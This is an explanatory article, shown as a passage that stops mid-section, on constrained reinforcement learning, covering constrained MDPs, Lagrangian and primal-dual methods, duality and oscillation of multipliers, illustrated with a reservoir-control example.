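# Constrained reinforcement learning and how it handles constraint violations

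## What does it mean to give a learning agent a constraint?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it a numerical reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second measured quantity, which the agent must keep below a maximum or above a minimum while earning as much reward as it can. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) covers applications including robot arms with a maximum torque, treatment plans with a maximum dose and power grids whose voltage must stay within a band. The standard mathematical model is the constrained Markov decision process, which is older than deep learning. Its basic reference is still Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which its publisher, Routledge, describes as a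 study of a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput.

### Rewards, policies and returns

A Markov decision process (MDP), the model without any constraint, consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. The agent chooses actions using its *policy*, which gives each available action a probability and is usually a neural network in current systems. The *return* is the total reward the agent collects. When a task has no natural end, designers keep the return finite by discounting, which means multiplying a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$.

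For example, a reservoir controller might choose once a day between supplying households, for a reward of 1, and diverting the water, for a reward of 2. Diverting leaves the households unserved. Every day is the same, so there is only one state, and a policy that ignores the past is defined by the probability $p$ of diverting. Its average daily reward is $2p + (1-p) = 1 + p$.

The policy gradient is a common way to train a policy. The agent acts under its current policy, compares the return after each action with the policy's average return from that state, and shifts its parameters to make the better-than-average actions more likely. For the reservoir, let $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, with $\theta$ the only parameter. The slope of the average reward in $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$, which is positive for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so every step raises $p$. The policy therefore approaches $p = 1$, two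 units a day, and the households get no water. This is the correct solution to the problem the designer wrote down, in which the households appear only as the smaller of two rewards.

### Adding a limit

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with one or more *costs*, signals that the agent receives alongside the reward, and a *limit* for each. In the notation of Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of a policy $\pi$, $J_{C_i}(\pi)$ is the expected discounted total of cost number $i$, and $d_i$ is its limit. The problem is then

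$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, m.$$

A policy is *feasible* if it meets every limit. The *violation* is the amount by which a cost exceeds its limit. Any violation disqualifies a policy, however much reward it collects.

Requirements often set a floor, or minimum. Suppose the water authority requires that the households have water on at least 70% of days. Let the cost be 1 on a day when they go unserved and 0 otherwise. The share of days served is 1 minus the average cost, so a floor of 0.7 on service is the same requirement as a limit of 0.3 on average cost. For any other quantity, changing the sign turns a floor into a limit, since $J_G(\pi) \ge f$ holds exactly when $J_{-G}(\pi) \le -f$. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) writes the whole model with floors, which doesn't change the theory.

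Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give one reason to prefer 0/1 costs to a flipped sign for yes-or-no requirements. When an agent can influence how long an episode lasts, bonuses encourage it to prolong the episode and penalties encourage it to finish early. To require the opposite behaviour, they replace the indicator $I$ with $1 - I$ and keep the direction of the constraint the same. A 0/1 cost also makes the limit easy to interpret. In the reservoir, the expected discounted cost is $p/(1-\gamma)$, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ a limit of 30 corresponds to a rate of 0.3.

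The average reward $1 + p$ rises with $p$, and the limit requires $p \le 0.3$, so the best policy diverts with probability 0.3 and earns an average of 1.3 a day.

This policy is random. An ordinary MDP never requires randomness, because some deterministic policy is always optimal. The reservoir has only two policies that use neither chance nor memory. "Always supply" earns 1.0, and "always divert" has an average cost of 1, which exceeds the limit by 0.7. In Altman's theory, policies that depend only on the current state are enough for a CMDP, provided they may randomise. A controller could reach the same long-run average without chance by diverting on three fixed days in every ten, but it would have to keep track of the date.

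Random policies are awkward in practice. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* notes that a company that decides at random what a customer gets will face questions about accountability and explanation, and a household left without water could reasonably ask the same questions. But excluding random policies creates a computational difficulty. The post gives a proof, credited to Eugene Feinberg, that even checking whether any deterministic, memoryless policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

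The best amount of randomness in a policy can also depend on where the system starts. The same post has a two-state example in which only the first step counts. In the left state, the agent can stay, which gives no reward, or move right, which gives a reward of 1 but scores −1 on a second measure whose average must be at least 0. In the right state, it can only stay, which gives 1 on both. If the system starts on the left with probability 0.6, the agent must choose to stay there at least a third of the time to meet the constraint. That minimum rises to three quarters if the probability is 0.8, so the policy that is optimal at 0.6 violates the constraint at 0.8.

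### Solving a small case exactly

When the designer knows all the probabilities and the states are few, linear programming (the maximisation of a weighted sum under linear inequalities) solves a CMDP exactly. The trick is to stop working with the policy and to work with how often each state and action occur together. Write $q_t(s,a)$ for the probability that, $t$ steps from the start, the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. The *occupancy measure* of its policy is

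$$x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left[\,q_0(s,a) + \gamma\, q_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 q_2(s,a) + \cdots\right].$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries add up to 1, so $x(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time the agent spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. Return and cost are both linear in these shares: $(1-\gamma)J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, and likewise for each cost. With $\mu$ the distribution of starting states and $P$ the transition probabilities, the program is

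$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c_i(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\,d_i \;\;\text{for each } i,$$

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,x(s',a') \;\;\text{for each } s.$$

The equalities require the time spent in each state to match the starts there plus the transitions into it. Any non-negative $x$ that satisfies them corresponds to some policy, and dividing each $x(s,a)$ by the total for its state recovers that policy. With the reservoir's single state, the balance equation reduces to $x_{\text{divert}} + x_{\text{supply}} = 1$, and the program's solution has $x_{\text{divert}} = 0.3$.

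In a slightly richer version of the reservoir example, one day in five is dry, at random, and diverted water earns 3 on a dry day and 2 on any other. Diverting earns 2 more than supplying on a dry day and 1 more on other days. The best plan therefore diverts on every dry day, which uses 0.2 of the allowed 0.3, and uses the remaining 0.1 by diverting at random on one in eight of the other days. The return is 1.5 a day. This policy randomises in only one of the two states, which is consistent with a result from Altman's book that with $n$ constraints there is always an optimal policy that randomises in at most $n$ states. Such a policy may still randomise every day for ever. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) describes optimal policies for which the number of constraints also limits the amount of randomising along any one run.

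The linear program has one variable for every state-action pair, and it requires the transition probabilities $P$. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* extends it to countably infinite state spaces, but the program then has infinitely many variables and must be approximated. When states are continuous, as with a robot's joint angles, or when the transition probabilities are unknown, the agent can't compute an exact solution. It has to search among policies using samples of its own experience, though the linear program still defines the correct answer.

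### What has to stay under the limit

In the dry-day version, the policy meets the 70% floor exactly, but the households go without water on every dry day. An *average constraint*, which limits expected cost, permits this. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui describe seven common ways to write a safety constraint, and the choice among them can matter more to the households than the choice of algorithm. For the original reservoir, with ten-day episodes and no discounting, let $c_t$ be 1 if the households go without water on day $t$.

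| What the limit applies to | Condition | A best policy | Return per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The average over episodes | $E[\sum_t c_t] \le 3$ | Divert each day with probability 0.3 | 1.3 |
| The expected cost of each day | $E[c_t] \le 0.3$ for every $t$ | The same | 1.3 |
| Every episode | $\Pr(\sum_t c_t \le 3) = 1$ | Divert on exactly three days | 1.3 |
| The probability of any unserved day | $\Pr(\text{some } c_t = 1) \le 0.3$ | With probability 0.3 divert on all ten days, otherwise never | 1.3 |
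| Every day | $\Pr(c_t = 0) = 1$ for every $t$ | Never divert | 1.0 |

Four of the five rows allow the same return, but households would get very different service under them. The policy in the probability row makes a single random choice on the first day. In three episodes out of ten, nobody has water for ten days in a row, yet this policy also satisfies the average constraint and the limit on each day's expected cost, because its expected cost is 0.3 on every day. A limit that applies to every episode excludes this policy without reducing the return. However, the controller needs the number of unserved days so far to stay within such a limit, so the designer must add that count to the state.

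A probability constraint limits how often things go wrong but not how badly. Once an unserved day has occurred, another nine don't count further against the constraint, so the optimal policy accepts them. Wachi and colleagues report that most work avoids solving such constraints directly. A common substitute limits the expected number of unserved days. Because this number is never smaller than the probability of at least one unserved day, the substitute guarantees that the original constraint is met, but it is stricter than necessary. Here it would allow an expected 0.3 unserved days in ten, a daily probability of 0.03, and a return of 1.03. Reservoir engineers were using constraints of this family decades ago. In *Performance Evaluation of a Stochastic Optimization Model for Reservoir Design and Management*, Houck and Datta (1981) evaluated a linear program for reservoirs with explicit reliability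 criteria.

The last row is a *per-step constraint*, which must hold at every moment. It suits irreversible damage, such as a joint broken by excessive torque. In the reservoir it lowers the return by 0.3 a day, because a floor that must hold every day rules out diverting. Kushwaha and colleagues note that designers often enforce such constraints with a separate mechanism outside the learned policy. A constraint can also limit the tail of the cost distribution, for instance the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes. Most algorithms nevertheless target the average constraint, largely for convenience. An expected total cost has the same mathematical form as an expected return, so the same methods can estimate both.

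### Whose shortage counts

Averaging over people raises the same difficulty as averaging over days. If the households are split into two districts of equal size and the controller decides for each one separately, it can meet a floor of 70% on the average share served by giving district A water every day and district B water on 40% of days.

An optimiser will choose that split whenever it raises the return, even slightly. Suppose diverting A's water earns a reward of 2, as before, diverting B's earns 2.2, and supplying either district earns 1. The return is the average reward of the two districts. Under the shared floor, the best policy never diverts A's water and diverts B's with probability 0.6, for a return of 1.36. If each district has its own cost and its own limit of 0.3, the best policy diverts water from each with probability 0.3, for a return of 1.33. The shared floor therefore raises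 the return by only 0.03 a day, while B bears the entire shortage.

The CMDP accommodates the remedy without any change, since $m$ can be as large as the designer likes. Researchers have trained classifiers under fairness constraints for 100 sub-groups at once. With more constraints, however, the agent must estimate each group's cost from fewer observations, and the set of feasible policies shrinks and may be empty. Each district's cost is also still an average over its streets.

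### Why not a fixed penalty?

A designer could skip the constraint and subtract a fixed penalty $w$ from the reward for every unserved day. Diverting then earns $2 - w$ and supplying earns 1. If $w$ is below 1, the best policy always diverts. If $w$ is above 1, it never does. At exactly 1 every policy earns the same, so the one that diverts 30% of the time is among the best, along with all the others, and the penalised problem gives no reason to pick it. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls the belief that the right weights turn a CMDP into an MDP the scalarization fallacy, and the reservoir is about the smallest case of it. (Lagrangian methods escape by moving the price, the multiplier, during training.)

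In other problems, no penalty makes the constrained solution even tie for the minimum. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), a paper on constraints in deep learning, gives the example of minimising $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below some $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The answer is $x = \arcsin \epsilon$. If a penalty $c \sin x$ replaces the limit, the minimum is always at an end of the interval. For $c$ below 1 it is at $\pi/2$, which breaks the limit, and for $c$ above 1 it is at 0, which leaves the allowance unused. This happens because of the curvature of the trade-off between objective and constraint, which a designer cannot check without solving the constrained problem.

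Where a suitable penalty does exist, finding it takes trial and error, and each guess requires a training run. Roy and colleagues measured this on a navigation task from video-game design. The agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and not running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven weights per requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. With the marker alone, every weight satisfied the requirement and many also gave good navigation. With marker and lava, 2 of 49 runs produced a policy that was both feasible and good. With all three requirements, none of 343 did. Seven values per weight is a coarse grid, and a good combination may well lie between its points; Roy and colleagues acknowledge that expert knowledge or a better search method would help. Still, each added requirement multiplied the number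 of runs in the grid by seven. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven training runs to find an acceptable coefficient even for a single requirement, that half of a network's parameters be zero.

The main argument for the constraint is that the designer states a required level instead of guessing how much weight to give it against other goals. Anyone can check "served on 70% of days" against the record, and lowering it to 60% is a visible decision. A penalty of 1.4 per unserved day doesn't commit the controller to any particular level of service, and, as Ramirez and colleagues stress, someone can lower it to 1.2 and describe the change as hyperparameter tuning.

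The advantage depends on measuring the cost in meaningful units. Roy and colleagues mention robot-control experiments in which the researchers had to train an agent without constraints to learn the normal range of costs before they could choose a limit. Ramirez and colleagues also restrict their argument to non-negotiable requirements. If the authority would give up a day of household supply for a large enough payment, it has an exchange rate between the two, and a penalty is the accurate way to express it.

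## How does a Lagrangian method turn a limit into a price?

A Lagrangian method subtracts a penalty for each unit of cost, as a designer might do by hand, but an update rule changes the size of the penalty during training according to the cost the agent actually incurs. The size of the penalty is the *multiplier*, written $\lambda$. For a CMDP with one cost, the *Lagrangian* combines return, cost and limit in a single number:

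$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so maximising $L$ means solving an ordinary MDP with reward $r - \lambda c$, which any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can attempt. The multiplier acts as a price, in units of reward, on each unit of cost. If there are several limits, each has its own multiplier and its own term in $L$.

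In the reservoir, where a policy diverts the water with probability $p$ and the limit on unserved days is 0.3, the Lagrangian per day is

$$L(p,\lambda) = (1+p) - \lambda(p - 0.3) = 1 + 0.3\lambda + (1-\lambda)p.$$

The coefficient of $p$ changes sign at $\lambda = 1$, so, as with the fixed penalty, the best policy always diverts when the price is below 1 and always supplies when it is above 1. At $\lambda = 1$, every $p$ gives 1.3. The right price of an unserved day is therefore 1, although at that price the policy that diverts 30% of the time scores no better than any other. The price also measures how much the best return rises as the limit is raised. Raising the limit from 0.3 to 0.4 would add 0.1 a day, which is the price times the change in the limit.

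A fixed price can work in other cases. In the version with dry days, diverting gains 2 on a dry day and 1 on any other day. If the limit were 0.2, any price between 1 and 2 would make the agent divert on every dry day and on no others, which is the best feasible policy. If the limit were 0.3, the right price would again be 1, and the agent would be indifferent between diverting and not diverting on ordinary days.

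### The saddle point and the two updates

Suppose that, for a given policy, an opponent picks the $\lambda$ that makes $L$ smallest. If the policy is feasible, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which leaves the return $J(\pi)$. If the policy's average cost exceeds the limit, the opponent can push $L$ down without bound. Maximising over policies against this opponent is therefore the original constrained problem. Lagrangian methods solve it in the opposite order,

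$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; g(\lambda), \qquad g(\lambda) = \max_{\pi} L(\pi,\lambda),$$

where $g$ is the *dual function*. A solution in which neither side can gain by changing its choice is a saddle point of $L$.

For every $\lambda$, $g(\lambda)$ is at least the best feasible return, because the term $-\lambda(J_C - d)$ is never negative for a feasible policy. In the reservoir example, $g(\lambda)$ is $2 - 0.7\lambda$ up to $\lambda = 1$ and $1 + 0.3\lambda$ after it, so its minimum is 1.3, at $\lambda = 1$. The slope of $g$, here $-0.7$ and then $0.3$, is in general the limit minus the average cost of the best policy at that price. Descending $g$ therefore means raising the price when the cost is over the limit and lowering it when the cost is under.

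Finding the best policy afresh for every price would take a full training run each time. *Primal-dual methods* instead alternate a small step on the policy's parameters $\theta$ with a small step on the price:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta_\theta \nabla_\theta \bigl[J(\pi_\theta) - \lambda J_C(\pi_\theta)\bigr], \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta_\lambda (J_C(\pi_\theta) - d)\bigr).$$

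In the reservoir example, the slope in the first update is $p(1-p)(1-\lambda)$, which is the policy gradient of the unconstrained problem multiplied by $1-\lambda$. Training therefore raises $p$ while the price $\lambda$ is below 1 and lowers it while the price is above 1. Taking the maximum with 0 keeps the price from going negative, which would reward cost. If the policy would meet the limit without a price, the price should fall to 0.

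### One iteration of PPO-Lagrangian

PPO-Lagrangian adds the price to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy gradient algorithm that, as skrl's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* describes it, alternates between collecting experience and improving the policy without moving it too far from the old one. PPO relies on the *advantage* of an action, which is how much more return the agent can expect after that action than the policy averages from the same state. PPO-Lagrangian also estimates a cost advantage, which is the same comparison for cost, and gives PPO the combination

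$$A = \frac{A_R - \lambda A_C}{1+\lambda}.$$

In this example, reservoir episodes last ten days, with a limit of three unserved days per episode. The policy diverts half the time, the multiplier starts at 0.4, and its step size $\eta_\lambda$ is 0.05. The agent runs a batch of episodes and counts about five unserved days in each. OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, next updates the multiplier using the mean episode cost, which here raises it by $0.05 \times (5-3)$ to 0.5. The algorithm then estimates the advantages. Diverting has a reward advantage of $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$ and a cost advantage of $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, so its combined advantage is $(0.5 - 0.25)/1.5$, or about 0.17. Because this is positive, PPO makes diverting more likely, even though the policy already leaves households without water for an average of about two days more than the limit per episode. With a multiplier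 of 2, the combined advantage would be about $-0.17$, and PPO would make diverting less likely.

Dividing by $1+\lambda$ doesn't change which policy is best at a given price. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) use it because a large multiplier would otherwise cause very large changes to the policy and destabilise learning. They also train separate networks, called critics, to predict future reward and future cost. A single critic trained on $r - \lambda c$ would be out of date whenever the price changed, and it can change quickly.

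### Learned prices against fixed ones

The approach is older than PPO. Vivek Borkar published an actor-critic algorithm (one that trains a policy and a critic together) for CMDPs in 2005, and Shalabh Bhatnagar and K. Lakshmanan published a version with function approximation in 2012. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) adapted the approach to constraints that a critic cannot learn directly. A critic learns by a recursion in which the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Discounted totals satisfy this recursion, but a limit on a quantity such as a robot's average torque over an episode does not. The paper's algorithm, RCPO, therefore trains the policy and the critic on the discounted total of $r - \lambda c$, but adjusts the multiplier using the real constraint, measured on complete episodes.

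Tessler and colleagues prove that the method converges to a feasible policy if every local minimum of the discounted cost meets the original limit. Their example is a robot that can always reduce its torque to zero, which minimizes the discounted cost and meets the limit. The proof guarantees a feasible policy at which the updates stop, but not necessarily the best feasible policy.

"Reward Constrained Policy Optimization" compares RCPO with PPO at several fixed penalties. The tests used six simulated robots with a limit of 25% on average torque. Each table cell gives average torque, then reward.

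| Robot | No penalty | Fixed penalty of 0.1 | RCPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94.4 | 32.8%, 16.5 | 24%, 72.7 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3364.1 | 13.6%, 823.5 | 25.2%, 591.6 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2610.7 | 15.7%, 865.9 | 26%, 1138.5 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617.1 | 28.5%, 1151.8 | 24.3%, 606.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2989.5 | 13.87%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1547.1 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1313.1 | 16.6%, 1012.2 | 15.2%, 1031.5 |

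The same fixed penalty left Swimmer and Humanoid over the limit and reduced HalfCheetah's reward to nothing. RCPO, which adapts the penalty, came much closer to the limit on most robots, though three of its six policies ended slightly above it. On Walker2d, however, PPO with no penalty met the limit and earned more than five times RCPO's reward, so the right penalty there was 0 or close to it.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration and benchmarked several constrained algorithms on Safety Gym, a new suite of simulated tasks. In 2020, Stooke and colleagues called the Lagrangian method a popular baseline.

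### Zero duality gap

Minimising $g$ gives an upper bound on the best feasible return. In a general optimisation problem, this bound can be higher than the best feasible return, and the difference is called the *duality gap*. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero for CMDPs if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit (Slater's condition). In the reservoir example, always supplying water meets Slater's condition because its cost is 0 and the limit is 0.3.

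This holds even though return is not a concave function of the policy, and non-concave problems often have a gap. The proof uses the occupancy measures of the linear program instead. If two policies have occupancy measures $x_1$ and $x_2$, any mixture of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is the occupancy measure of some third policy, whose return and costs are the same mixture of the originals. So the best return is a concave function of the limit, which rules out a gap by a standard theorem. Concavity here means that each extra unit of allowance adds at most as much return as the one before. In the dry-day reservoir, for instance, the best return rises by 2 per unit of allowance until the limit reaches 0.2, and by 1 per unit after that.

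The result depends on allowing every random policy. If the reservoir controller could not randomize or use memory, its best feasible return would be 1.0, from always supplying. The dual function would be unchanged, with a minimum of 1.3, so there would be a gap of 0.3. The result also assumes one fixed set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where a transition probability may lie anywhere in a range and the gap is no longer zero.

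A neural network cannot represent every policy. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total error $\epsilon$ in every state, the dual value falls below the true optimum by at most a constant times $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, dividing by $1-\gamma$ multiplies the error by 100. The constant also grows with the multipliers, so the guarantee is weaker when meeting the limit requires giving up a lot of reward. They acknowledge that the usual networks, which output only the mean and perhaps the variance of an action, generally can't match every policy this closely.

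In their experiment, an agent had to cross a grid by one of two bridges, avoiding the unsafe one with 99% probability. When they used a shortest-path algorithm to find the exact best path at each price, the gap effectively vanished. With a single policy gradient step per price update, it shrank more slowly and only to near zero. The gap was larger for coarser policies, which had to treat neighbouring cells alike, and with the coarsest the agent couldn't learn a successful policy.

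### The right price and the wrong policy

A zero gap means that the two problems have the same optimal value, but a policy that is best at the optimal price can still be infeasible. In the reservoir example at $\lambda = 1$, "always divert" maximises the Lagrangian, with the correct value of 1.3, but its average cost exceeds the limit by 0.7.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) explains why this should be common. The optimal policies of the constrained problem are always among those that maximise the Lagrangian at the best price. If only one policy maximises it, that policy must be the right one. But CMDPs often require a random policy. In that case, a deterministic policy also maximises the Lagrangian, as in any ordinary MDP, but doesn't solve the constrained problem.

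The counterexample is an agent that monitors two regions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, from a base $R_0$. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. The solution is easy to find by hand. If the agent always chooses between its two available moves with equal probability, it spends a third of its time at the base and a third in each region.

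No weighting of the rewards singles out the desired behaviour. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each step at the base, $\lambda_1$ for each step in $R_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for each step in $R_2$. If both weights are below 1, the best policy returns to the base at every opportunity and spends half its time there. That leaves half for the two regions, but the constraints require two thirds. If the larger weight is above 1, the best policy goes to that region and never leaves. If the larger weight is exactly 1, some policies tie for best. The desired policy is among them only when both weights equal 1, and then every policy earns 1 per step, including one that stays in $R_1$ forever.

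Calvo-Fullana and colleagues respond by making the multiplier part of the state instead of searching for a single best value. During training, the algorithm samples many combinations of state and multiplier, and trains one policy $\pi(s,\lambda)$ to do well with whatever multiplier it receives. The multiplier is updated only when the agent is in use. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps with the current multiplier, compares its cost with the limit, adjusts the multiplier and repeats the process.

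In the reservoir, the trained policy would divert below a price of 1 and supply above it. Suppose the price starts at 0, the controller updates it every day with a step size of 0.1, and ties go to the households. An unserved day adds $0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.07$ to the price and a served day subtracts 0.03. The controller diverts for the first 15 days, which brings the price to 1.05. It then repeats a ten-day cycle, diverting on the third, seventh and tenth days. In the long run it diverts on 30% of days, although it does not follow the 30% policy on any day. In the previous section, a controller that made no random choices had to keep track of the date. Here, the controller instead keeps track of the price, which is proportional to the number of unserved days so far in excess of the allowance.

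Their theorem guarantees in general that the average cost over the agent's actual history meets every limit in the long run with probability 1. It requires that some policy meets every limit with room to spare, that costs are bounded, and that each period's average cost is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's cost. Under these conditions, the agent's average reward is also within $\eta_\lambda B^2/2$ of the optimum, where $B$ bounds how far a single step's cost can be from the limit. For the reservoir, that bound is about 0.025 a day. In a larger test, an agent moved around a square and had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements.

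The guarantee requires the agent to measure its costs and update the price for as long as it operates, because the policy at any one price may be far from feasible. The guarantee also applies only in the long run. Over 1,000 days, the reservoir controller leaves the households without water on 310, and it never makes up for the ten excess days from the start. A more conventional remedy is to average all the policies from training, which recovers the optimal policy. But averaging the parameters of neural networks doesn't average their behaviour, so the designer would have to store every network.

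### Why the price moves slowly

Proofs of convergence for primal-dual methods usually require the multiplier to change much more slowly than the policy. Tessler and colleagues assume step sizes that shrink over time, with $\eta_\lambda/\eta_\theta$ tending to 0. The multiplier is then almost constant while the policy adapts, so the policy has time to settle near a local optimum for it. By each multiplier update, the policy has in effect finished adapting, so the measured cost gives the correct downhill direction on $g$. If both changed at the same speed, the multiplier would respond to the cost of a policy that was still adapting to an earlier multiplier value. In the robot experiments, the policy's learning rate was 600 times the multiplier's.

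Stooke and colleagues point out that, as a result, many policies may violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect. In the reservoir example, with a step size of 0.1, the price takes 15 updates to pass 1, and the policy diverts water every day until then. With a step size of 0.01, it takes 143 updates. The smaller step brings the long-run return closer to the optimum, but it leaves households without water for nearly ten times as many days at the start.

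Starting with a larger multiplier shortens this phase. Tessler and colleagues did this in a simulated Mars rover task, starting the multiplier at 0.6. But the designer rarely knows what starting value to use. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* warns that a large initial value or learning rate may leave the agent with little reward, while small ones may lead to violations.

Even when the multiplier changes faster, the policy still takes time to relearn. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran an ordinary primal-dual method on the monitoring problem, the price of $R_1$ passed 1 after about 382,000 rollouts (runs of ten steps), but the policy switched only after about 390,000. The price kept rising in the meantime, so it overshot. The same delay when the price falls makes price and cost oscillate.

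## Why do the multiplier and the cost oscillate during training, and what damps them?

The multiplier overshoots when the policy takes time to relearn, but the multiplier and the cost can oscillate even when the policy adapts instantly. Suppose the reservoir controller always has the best policy for the current multiplier, which is to divert every day when the multiplier is below 1 and to supply every day when it is 1 or above. The multiplier starts at 0 and its step size is 0.5. Each update adds $0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.35$ to the multiplier when the policy diverts and subtracts $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$ when it supplies. The first eight values are 0, 0.35, 0.70, 1.05, 0.90, 1.25, 1.10 and 0.95. Once the multiplier reaches 1.05, it repeats a cycle of ten updates, and the policy diverts in three of them, when the multiplier is 0.90, 0.95 and 0.85.

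The long-run average cost approaches the limit of 0.3, but no policy in the cycle diverts on 30% of days. If the designer stops training and keeps the latest policy, the households get water either every day or never. A smaller step of 0.05 keeps the multiplier between 0.985 and 1.035, but the policy still jumps from one extreme to the other. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use a cycle like this one, but their agent keeps updating the multiplier after training, whereas an ordinary training run ends with a single policy.

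The policy jumps because the Lagrangian is linear in $p$ for any fixed multiplier $\lambda$. It is also linear in $\lambda$ for any fixed policy. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, as a result, when $\lambda$ is limited to the range from 0 to some maximum, the Lagrangian is minimised at $\lambda = 0$ if the policy's average cost is below the limit and at the maximum if it is above. This happens even with exact cost estimates. At the solution, $p = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 1$, changing $p$ alone cannot raise the Lagrangian and changing $\lambda$ alone cannot lower it, but nothing returns them to these values once they have moved away.

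### A spring without friction

Deep reinforcement learning changes the policy in small steps, which removes the jumps but not the oscillation. Suppose that $p$ and the price change at these rates, with a dot for the change per update:

$$\dot p = a\,(1-\lambda), \qquad \dot\lambda = b\,(p - 0.3).$$

(Real training changes the parameter $\theta$ instead of $p$, which distorts the cycle without damping it.) Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

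$$\ddot p + ab\,(p - 0.3) = 0,$$

which is the equation of a weight on a spring with no friction. The limit is the rest position.

With $a = b = 0.01$, suppose training starts with the right policy, $p = 0.3$, but a multiplier of 0.8. The penalty for diverting is too small, so $p$ rises, peaking at 0.5 when the multiplier reaches 1. The multiplier continues to rise because the cost is still over the limit, and it peaks at 1.2 just as $p$ gets back to 0.3. $p$ then keeps falling, down to 0.1. A full cycle takes about 628 updates, and in this model the swings never shrink.

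The multiplier therefore lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle. The same lag is familiar in control engineering from *integral control*, in which the correction is proportional to the sum of all past errors. Stooke and colleagues point out that the ordinary multiplier update is integral control of the constraint, and they show a training run in which the multiplier lags the cost by the expected 90 degrees.

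The general version goes back to a 1988 analysis of neural networks by Platt and Barr, which Stooke and colleagues restate. For parameters $x$, an objective $f$ to minimise and a constraint $g(x) = 0$, the two updates are $\dot x = -\nabla f - \lambda \nabla g$ and $\dot\lambda = \alpha g$. Differentiating $\dot x$ and substituting $\dot\lambda$ gives

$$\ddot x + A\dot x + \alpha\, g\,\nabla g = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g.$$

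The last term acts like a spring, pulling the parameters towards $g = 0$. The middle term acts like friction and comes from $A$, the curvature of the objective and the constraint. Platt and Barr showed that if $A$ is positive definite, meaning that there is friction in every direction, the system converges to a solution that satisfies the constraint, though it may oscillate on the way.

In the reservoir, $A$ is zero because reward and cost are both linear in $p$. In any CMDP, return and cost are likewise linear in the occupancy measure, so there is never any damping in those coordinates. A neural network's parameters introduce curvature, but that curvature isn't guaranteed to have the sign that damps the oscillation.

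The model also predicts how step sizes affect the oscillation. If the multiplier starts with an error of $\delta$ and the policy starts at its correct value, $p$ swings by $\delta\sqrt{a/b}$ on either side of the limit. Quadrupling $b$ alone halves both the swing and the length of the cycle. Quadrupling both rates cuts the cycle to a quarter of its length and leaves the swing unchanged. Experiments have found both effects. When Stooke and colleagues raised only the multiplier's learning rate, the oscillations became shorter and smaller. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) uses one learning rate for both policy and multiplier, and raising it made the oscillation faster but no smaller.

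### Adding friction

Stooke and colleagues add friction through the price. They keep the integral term and add one proportional to the current excess of cost over the limit. In the equation for $\dot\lambda$, the new term is the rate at which the constraint value changes:

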